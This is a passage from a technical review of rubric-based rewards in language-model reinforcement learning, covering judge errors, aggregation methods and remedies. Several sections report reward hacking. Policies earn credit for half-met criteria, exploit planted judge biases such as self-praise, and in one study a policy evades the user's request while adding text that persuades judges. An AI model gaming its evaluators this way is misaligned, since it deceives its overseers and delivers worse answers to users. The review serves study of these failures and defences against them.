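| D | 2 | No | Yes | 2 |
| E | 1 | No | Yes | 3 |

Criterion A does not count because its credit is not new. The other four criteria have a total weight of 10. The whole panel rejects C and E, which have a total weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 40%. D does not count as exploitation because one panel member accepts it.

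Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The team repeated the medical run under the weak judge with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

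The rate can rise even if the policy is not finding more errors to exploit, because genuine improvements may have become rarer, or because a criterion that alternates between credited and uncredited counts as new each time. But HealthBench results also suggest that training under the weak judge did harm. The score of the policy trained under that judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

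Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' decisions with those of medical and science experts, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) scored 80, and the weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel was better than the weak judge but no better than the strong one, so some of the exploitation it found under the strong judge may be the panel's own mistakes.

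Across the four runs, the judges wrongly gave credit 53,447 times, and other language models sorted these errors into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some of them. If a criterion asks for a dose and a maximum duration, for example, the judge might accept a response that gives only the dose. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the response at most implied it. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something related but not specific enough, such as a general warning about side effects when the criterion required a particular one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policies produced more and more of the responses that the judge already tended to misread, rather than finding new ways to mislead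 it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that is cheaper than running the panel. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it. Within each run, its movements correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97), and it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's scores gave no such warning because they were still rising at or near the end of training.

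### Which errors a policy finds

In ordinary training runs, nobody knows a judge's biases beforehand. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed in which researchers plant the bias themselves. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature. The paper used four kinds of feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular format. CHERRL records the two scores separately, so researchers can see when the bonus starts to drive the total.

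Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, for a total of eight runs. In six runs, the policy began exploiting the bias between steps 68 and 478. They suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the policy to find in the time available.

Exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good responses. In the instruction-following runs, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful responses, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful responses, and exploitation did not begin until step 478. This fits with GRPO, which also reinforces whatever happens to accompany the good content. There were only six runs, but the order was the same on both datasets.

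The planted biases also harmed performance. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On an instruction-following test, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. A benchmark with its own judge can fail to reveal this harm. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares responses, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bias scored 8.5.

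A policy has to produce a feature before training can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this to predict which flaw in a judge a policy would exploit first in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They multiplied the rate at which the policy produced a worthless type of answer by the rate at which the judge accepted it, and called the product exposure. Suppose each training step has 256 responses. If 2% are of a worthless type that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the policy receives about three undeserved rewards per step. If 0.1% are of another worthless type that the judge accepts 95% of the time, the policy receives about one every four steps, even though the judge is worse at spotting this type.

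Across seven judges, 12 of the main training runs ended in exploitation. The type of answer with the highest exposure spread first in all 12, while the type the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. These judges checked maths answers rather than applying rubrics, and Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy the worthless answers beforehand because it hardly ever produced them on its own. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. When few rollouts in a group solve the problem, one that the judge wrongly accepts gets a large advantage.

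Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and similarly concluded that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Suppose a judge makes random mistakes, accepting 20% of bad responses and rejecting 10% of good ones. Bad responses then earn 0.2 on average and good ones 0.9. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the training signal is weaker but still favours good responses. In one experiment they cite, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of maths questions still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% for a model trained with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain keyword, and the model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

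The errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found are not random in this sense, because a policy can learn to trigger them by mentioning half of what a criterion requires or by staying close to the topic.

### Remedies for judge errors

A stronger judge helps, but it has to score every rollout. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its stronger judge costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. The paper's method instead keeps the cheaper judge and randomly leaves out part of the rubric, typically 30% to 50% of the criteria, at each training step. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only when that criterion is in use, while a response that is better in many ways still scores well.

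Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the policy on a benchmark outside the training data. When the largest model was trained on the full medical rubrics, its score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The table gives the largest model's scores from Claude.

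| Domain | Criteria left out | Peak (%) | Average over steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Stopping at the peak would have been better than continuing with dropout, but finding the peak takes a stronger judge or a warning sign like the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose. Dropout adds almost no overhead and helps when nobody is monitoring training that closely. The best proportion of criteria to leave out varied with model and domain, and leaving out 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none.

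Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make dropout less effective. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out similar criteria together, which raised Claude's scores further in both domains and at every model size. They ran each condition once and present their explanation of why dropout works as an intuition.

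A judge can also reason before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge, the same model Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong judge. Liu and Yu's team had it score about 164,000 responses, then used the scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some learned to give a score directly, while others also learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. The team then used the small judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

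Every policy trained with a direct judge ended up exploiting it, scoring high with its own judge while its scores from the reference model fell. Larger direct judges only delayed this. Giving a direct judge rubrics written by the reference model raised its agreement with that model from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale, but the policies still learned to exploit it. Switching a direct judge to pairwise comparison did not prevent exploitation either, and it made training about six times slower. OpenRS avoids most of that slowdown by using a single comparison response, but Liu and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that pairwise comparison alone prevents exploitation.

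The reasoning judges did not solve the problem, although the policies trained with them also earned high scores from the reference judge. A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to avoid the user's request and to add text that persuaded judges this was correct. It did so in all of the more than 100 responses the team inspected. Warning the reference judge about the pattern in its instructions did not help. The responses also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard, where the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, just below the 92.4% of OpenAI's much more capable o3.

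High scores from a second, stronger judge therefore don't prove quality. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing their panel from three model families, though the three could still share a weakness. The flat exploitation rate under their strong judge is also less reassuring, because their medical and science runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, whereas the reference judge's scores in Liu and colleagues' runs rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000. The steps differed in size and the rewards were different, so longer training might not have ended the same way, but the medical and science runs were too short to rule it out.

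There is little evidence for other defences. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge does not help with qualities that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the medical policy trained under the strong judge with responses from the model before reinforcement learning. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

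The makeup of the rubrics may explain the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 9% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or the response to avoid something. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became 2.8 times longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on a rebalanced rubric, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

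The comparison without a rubric also favoured some qualities over others, because the judges were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark down padding. Someone who wanted the most thorough answer possible might have preferred the rubric's scoring. But a loss of factual accuracy is hard to defend as a matter of taste, and the policy's HealthBench score improved despite it, probably in part because 76% of that benchmark's weight also rewards answers for what they include.

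Some of the decline came from judge errors. When the panel rated the medical responses overall, without using the rubric, the rating fell by 2.26 points after training under the weak judge and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge therefore removed more than half of the loss in both domains. The remaining loss is consistent with an incomplete rubric.

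One way to fill the gaps is to add criteria as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a gap, in which the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide awards points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that mentions this gets full marks whether it adds an irrelevant fact about solubility or the useful detail that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

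Their method, OnlineRubrics, takes pairs of responses to the same prompt during training, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. Another language model looks for meaningful differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. It is told to favour criteria that separate helpful responses from "those gaming the system". Eight comparisons add about eight new criteria to the rubric after duplicates are removed, and training continues with the longer rubric.

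Rezaei and colleagues also prove that missing criteria cause an error in the training gradient that is at most proportional to the total weight of those criteria. This supports adding criteria, provided the new ones reflect what people want.

The team started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and human-written rubrics. The table gives results on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the model's responses with those of a baseline model. The last column adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses.

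| Reward | Win rate (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| With the same extra criteria for every prompt | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| With extra criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| With OnlineRubrics, compared with the initial model | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| With OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 |

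OnlineRubrics had the highest win rates, but adjusting for length removed most of the improvement. Human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points before the adjustment and not at all after it, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics encourage long answers. The adjusted gain from OnlineRubrics was 2 to 3 points. The gain was similar on GPQA-Diamond, where length should matter less. After training on science and maths prompts, accuracy was 36.2% with human-written rubrics and about 38% with OnlineRubrics.

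The new criteria fill gaps in the rubric but don't correct the judge's mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini checked both the old and new criteria in these runs, so the policy could still earn credit for a criterion it had only half satisfied.

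## What a weighted sum of scores can and cannot express

Training needs a single reward for each rollout, so the scores must be combined even if the judge is perfect and the rubric is complete. The usual method is a weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation, which *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) still describes as the default for rubric rewards. A weighted sum is simple and, for average scores, more capable than it looks, but it is much less suited to ensuring that each individual answer is acceptable.

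### Weights as exchange rates

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) illustrates linear scalarisation with a mine that produces several minerals. If each score is the number of kilos of one mineral and each weight is its price per kilo, the weighted sum is the market value of the output. A weighted sum suits the mine because the price of a kilo of one mineral doesn't depend on how much of the others there is.

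The qualities of a conversation rarely trade off at a fixed rate, but a weighted sum applies one. With weights of 0.5 on knowledge and 0.5 on style, a gain of 0.3 in style always makes up for a loss of 0.3 in knowledge, even if the reply then contains no knowledge. Making up for failure on one criterion with points from others is called compensation, and it can happen even when the weights reflect importance. Under the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, four optional criteria together count for more than an essential one (1.2 against 1.0), so a response that satisfies those four but misses the essential one scores higher than one that does the reverse. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues against weighted sums for this reason and withholds the reward when a response fails an essential criterion.

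How much each criterion counts depends on the gap between its scores for good and bad responses, as well as on its weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that a judge may separate good from bad responses correctly on every criterion, but by different margins. Suppose it gives 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure on one criterion, and 0.6 and 0.4 on another. With equal weights, succeeding rather than failing on the first criterion adds four times as much reward as doing so on the second.

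### The policy that a weighted sum aims for

If the policy π could be any distribution over responses, the one with the highest average reward after the KL penalty would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((w_1 r_1 + … + w_m r_m) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective shows why. The objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), in which only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

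*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes this solution as an exponential tilting of the original policy. Each dimension multiplies a response's probability by a factor of exp(w_k r_k / β). If β is 0.1 and style has a weight of 0.5, scoring 0.2 higher on style makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to other responses. Scoring 0.2 lower on knowledge, at the same weight, cancels this exactly. Two responses with equal weighted sums therefore keep the relative probabilities they had before training, even if one has very uneven scores.

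Only the ratio of the weights to β matters here, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. A training run only approximates π*, but the formula describes the optimum for the given reward.

### Why a mixture can beat a balanced answer

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with knowledge and style scores of (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.4, 0.4) for C. If knowledge has weight w and style has weight 1 − w, A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.4. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights selects C.

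With a KL penalty, C becomes rarer but does not disappear. If all three responses are equally likely before training and the weights are equal, C's share falls from 33% to 16% when β is 0.1, and to about 0.3% when β is 0.02.

Judged by average scores, not selecting C is the right outcome. A policy that chooses A or B with equal probability averages 0.5 on both dimensions, so it dominates a policy that always gives C. The weighted sum isn't biased against balance as such, since equal weights would select C if it scored (0.6, 0.6).

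Mixing works for any two policies. If a policy follows π_1 with probability λ and π_2 otherwise, its average reward vector is

λ v_1 + (1 − λ) v_2,

where v_1 and v_2 are the averages of the two policies. This point lies on the straight line between them. The averages that all possible response distributions can achieve therefore form a convex set, which means a set that contains the whole line between any two of its points.

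A convex set has no dents, so through any Pareto-optimal point on its edge you can draw a straight line that leaves the whole set on one side. (With more than two dimensions, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.) The slope of the line gives non-negative weights under which no other achievable average scores higher. So every Pareto-optimal average maximises some weighted sum.

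Roijers and colleagues show that, in sequential decision problems, mixing policies that are each optimal for some weights is enough to produce the whole Pareto front. Weighted sums can miss parts of the front if a policy must always choose the same action in a given situation, but a language model samples its responses, so it doesn't have this restriction.

This result doesn't guarantee that weights can single out the desired point. In the example, A, B and every mixture of the two score 0.5 under equal weights. Without a KL penalty, moving the weights to 0.51 and 0.49 makes "always A" the only optimum. The penalty makes the change gradual. With β at 0.1 and the two responses equally likely at the start, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 make A about 2.7 times as likely as B.

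The larger problem is that each user receives a single answer, not the average. Under the coin toss, half of the users get an answer with no style and the other half get one with no knowledge. Roijers and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where a policy that gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects, and the next patient little relief with few side effects, may look excellent on average even though it serves both badly.

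### The utility of the average and the average utility

Let u be a function that turns a reward vector r into a measure of how satisfied the user is. There are two ways to evaluate a policy with it:

utility of the average = u(E[r])

average utility = E[u(r)]

Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning distinguishes two ways to combine a policy's returns on several objectives into one score. Scalarised expected returns average each objective's return over episodes and then combine the averages, while expected scalarised returns combine the returns within each episode and then average the results. The two are equal for a weighted sum, but with a nonlinear function they can rank two policies in opposite orders.

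Roijers and colleagues give an example in which u multiplies the two scores. One action leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and the other always leads to (1, 1). If we leave out their discounting of later rewards, the risky action averages (1.5, 1.5), which has a utility of 2.25, compared with 1 for the safe action. But both outcomes of the risky action have a utility of 0, so its average utility is 0, and the safe action is better by that measure.

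The right calculation depends on how people use the policy. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer, so early days make up for late ones and the average journey matters. The other pays a fine for each late arrival and needs every journey to go well. Someone who asks an assistant a single question is more like the second commuter. The utility of the average might suit a user who asks for ten slogans and wants a varied set.

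RLHF and GRPO can optimise average utility without changing the algorithm, since they already compute a reward for each rollout and maximise its average. The developer only has to apply u to each reward vector. Hayes and colleagues warn that many reinforcement learning methods can't handle a nonlinear u, because the utility of a total is not the sum of the utilities of its parts. This problem doesn't arise when each complete response receives one reward.

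*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes between applying a utility function u to the total scores for a whole episode and applying it to the scores at every step. The difference can matter in conversations with several turns. Suppose an assistant is scored on informativeness and warmth, and u takes the lower of the two scores. If its first turn scores (1, 0) and its second (0, 1), the total is (1, 1), which has a utility of 1, but each turn has a utility of 0. Applying u at every step therefore requires each turn to be both informative and warm, while applying it to the total accepts an informative turn followed by a warm one.

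### Minimum, product and log-sigmoid

Taking the minimum or the product of the scores makes the balanced response the best of the three.

| Response | Knowledge | Style | Equal weights | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1, C's share under the ideal policy rises to 96% when the reward is the minimum of the scores and 71% when it is their product. The coin toss between A and B scores zero under both.

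The minimum and the product both have drawbacks for training. The minimum does not reward improvement outside the weakest dimension, so (0.4, 1.0) scores no higher than (0.4, 0.4). The product does reward that improvement, but it gives (1, 0) the same zero as (0, 0). If none of a policy's replies have any style, they all score zero however knowledgeable they are, so the product cannot train the policy to become more knowledgeable.

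With yes-or-no criteria, the minimum and the product both equal 1 if the response satisfies every criterion and 0 otherwise. On a long rubric, very few responses score 1. If a policy satisfies each of 30 criteria independently 90% of the time, only 4% of its responses satisfy all of them. About 71% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no such response and would give GRPO no learning signal. A single mistake by the judge could also reduce the reward for a perfect response to 0.

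Wang and colleagues propose a softer combination for reward models trained on human comparisons. The reward is

u(x, y) = log σ(r_1 − c_1) + … + log σ(r_m − c_m),

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model and c_k is the reward of a reference response that counts as good enough on dimension k. According to that model, σ(r_k − c_k) is the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference on that dimension. If the judgements on different dimensions are independent for a given prompt and response, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the response is good in every respect. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. With β at 1, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by this chance.

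In their example, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The raw Bradley–Terry rewards sum to about 4.4 for both, so an equally weighted sum favours neither. The chance of being good on both properties is 81% for the balanced response and 45% for the other, and the transformed reward makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely relative to the other.

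The transformation also reduces the reward for improving responses that are already good. Raising the chance of being good from 99% to 99.9% makes a response ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. A reward model probably can't tell such responses apart reliably, so training on the raw reward can change the policy a lot based on little more than noise.

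Wang and colleagues tested the method on conversations between people and an assistant, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO and compared the transformed sum with the best weighted sum from a range of weights. A response won if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median response on both properties. Training on the transformed sum produced more wins at every distance from the starting model. The transformed sum also did better when the team generated up to 191 responses and picked the one with the highest combined reward, so the benefit didn't depend on reinforcement learning.

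The test somewhat favoured the transformation because it required success on both properties, which the transformed reward is designed to encourage. The method also requires choosing reference values, which resembles setting weights. A low reference value c_k makes the reward for that property level off early, and training then concentrates on the other one. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid function did worse than the raw reward when every prompt had the same reference value.

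The assumption that criteria are independent is doubtful for many rubrics. If a response recommends the wrong drug, a correct explanation of the dose for that drug shouldn't earn credit. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises weighted sums for treating a rubric as an unordered checklist. Its method represents the dependencies between criteria as a graph and adjusts the scores before adding them.

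### Compensation in a medical rubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether compensation damages real training runs. The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using GRPO with eight rollouts per question, 300 steps and no KL penalty. The rubrics typically had 20 to 30 criteria, and the reward was the normalised weighted sum of the judge's verdicts, a method called explicit aggregation.

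The team then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, which are similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria agreed by doctors, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. The training rubrics did not include these criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, scored both.

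The 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. One was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. In a longer run of checkpoints, most of the decline came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

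The cause may lie in what the reward pays for. Let p_i be the probability that a response satisfies criterion i, and let W be the total weight. For criteria with positive weights, the expected reward is

(w_1 p_1 + … + w_m p_m) / W,

so a small increase in p_i raises it at the rate w_i / W, whatever else the response contains. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water may pay equally well, though the reminder is much easier to learn.

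Before training, the team checked this by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning shifted the reward by about 1 point, so the 7.3-point gain was well above the noise.

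### Paying for groups of criteria

The paper's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, each covering one part of the medical task. A response earns a group's weight only if it satisfies every criterion in the group. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, a language model sorted 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20).

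If W_k is the total weight of group k and the criteria hold independently, the expected reward is the sum over groups of

(W_k / W) · (product of p_i for all criteria i in group k).

Increasing p_i now raises the expected reward at the rate

(W_k / W) · (product of p_j for the other criteria in the group).

Suppose a group has three criteria of weight 1 in a rubric with a total weight of 10. The policy satisfies two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, each independently of the others. Under a weighted sum, expected reward rises at a rate of 0.1 with the probability of satisfying any one of them. If the group is rewarded only when all three are satisfied, the rate is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.027 for an easy criterion and 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243 for the hard one, so the incentive to improve on the hard criterion is nine times as strong. But if the policy satisfied each criterion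 only 10% of the time, each rate would be 0.003, and the policy would have little to learn from.

These rates describe only the reward. Training also depends on how easily the policy can change each p_i. In practice, ProRubric's judge gives one verdict per group instead of multiplying separate verdicts. The language model that forms the groups rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge decides whether the response meets it. The description ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the response fail the whole group, such as presenting an urgent situation as non-urgent.

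The table compares ways of training the smaller model. Except for the untrained model, the figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
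| Weighted sum, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 30.5 | 48.0 | 4,900 |

ProRubric beat the weighted sum on both measures. For the larger model, appropriateness was 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the smaller model had lost, so part of the loss must have come from how the criteria were combined.

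Length doesn't explain the difference. Halving the length limit made responses 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about 1 point. Changing the weights did not help either, although the team tried only one set, which tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicates, and penalised unnecessary tests.

A strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness but removed most of the gain in coverage. The team concludes that the penalty works only by stopping the model from learning. That conclusion is fair for the weighted sum but less so for ProRubric. With β at 0.01, ProRubric gained 3.9 points of coverage over the untrained model and lost 6.1 points of appropriateness, a much milder trade-off than without the penalty.

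The ranking was also the same with other judges. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower appropriateness scores overall, with 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 for the weighted sum and 20.3 for ProRubric. A judge from the same family as the training judge gave 78.0, 69.8 and 75.9. The order was the same but the drop from the untrained model was much smaller, so a team that evaluated its model with a judge from the training judge's family could underestimate the damage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with doctors' verdicts almost as well as doctors agreed with one another, with scores of 0.62 and 0.65 respectively.

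### One overall rating instead of separate verdicts

ProRubric did no better on medical questions than implicit aggregation, a simpler method in which the judge gives one overall rating. ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness with the smaller model and 45.8 with the larger one, compared with 36.7 and 47.6 for implicit aggregation. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best overall results with implicit aggregation, and found that explicit weighted sums offer more control but can be brittle.

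Unlike a weighted sum with modest fixed weights, a judge that gives an overall rating can treat one serious failure as decisive, though it may not do so for every response.

Two other variants suggest that a strict all-or-nothing rule isn't essential. When the judge could give partial credit for each of ProRubric's groups of criteria, coverage was 35.1 and appropriateness 36.3, almost the same as with yes-or-no verdicts. Merging all the criteria into one group gave an appropriateness of 36.9 but a lower coverage of 33.5. With only one verdict per response, about two thirds of the groups of rollouts had identical rewards and so produced no update. None of the variants that did well had the judge score each criterion alone and then add up the scores.

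On scientific questions, rewriting the groups mattered more. The weighted sum lowered the model's score on a general test of appropriateness by 11.2 points, and ProRubric recovered 7.5 of them. Grouping the original criteria or giving one overall rating recovered at most 3.2. Scientific criteria often require a particular derivation, and the team suggests that a long list of such criteria is too much for the judge to assess at once.

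### Where the improvement stops

ProRubric's medical model still scored much lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, 36.8 against 54.1. Grouping prevents high scores from offsetting low ones within a group, but the reward still adds up the groups, so extra material can raise it. ProRubric's responses were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in about two thirds of the decided cases, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

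Part of the remaining problem is what the rubric leaves out, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues explained similar results. The ProRubric team added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. With the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping did. The score rose to 43.1 with ProRubric and 44.1 with the overall rating, and coverage did not fall. Some improvement was likely because the new criterion closely resembles what the doctors' criteria test. Still, the gains suggest that better criteria and better ways of combining them can complement each other.

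Supervised fine-tuning did better still on the medical measures. After imitating high-scoring responses from the dataset that supplied the medical rubrics, the smaller model reached an appropriateness of 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. But it did worse than the untrained model on multiple-choice tests in medicine and science. ProRubric had the highest average over seven benchmarks, 46.9, compared with 45.6 for the weighted sum and 45.0 for supervised fine-tuning.

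The harm from weighted sums also varied greatly by domain. The team trained a separate model for each domain and scored the results on four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding repetition. The first two columns of figures show the change from the untrained model. The last two show how often judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained with a weighted sum, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

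| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In writing, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the model trained with a weighted sum, and its appropriateness improved too. In dialogue, both judges also preferred the trained model, though GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly. It scored lower on appropriateness there, mostly because it included unnecessary or repetitive material, which the judges apparently tolerated because the answers were more complete. In science, the two judges disagreed almost completely about whether the extra detail was worth including.

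Compensation is therefore most harmful when one missed decision can ruin an answer, as in medical triage. It does less harm in fiction, where a story with a weak ending and a vivid setting may still be good. The experiment can't establish that the type of task explains the difference, though, because the rubrics also differed. Science had about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the other domains had 27 to 32, all positive. Compensation can even help when the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, which rewards thorough coverage of a research topic, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1.

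## Turning several rewards into one training signal in GRPO

Most projects with several rewards add them up and run GRPO on the total. GRPO then rescales the total within each group of rollouts, which affects how training responds to the individual rewards. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that this rescaling suits a single reward better than a sum, and propose other formulas for the advantage.

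### What GRPO does to a summed reward

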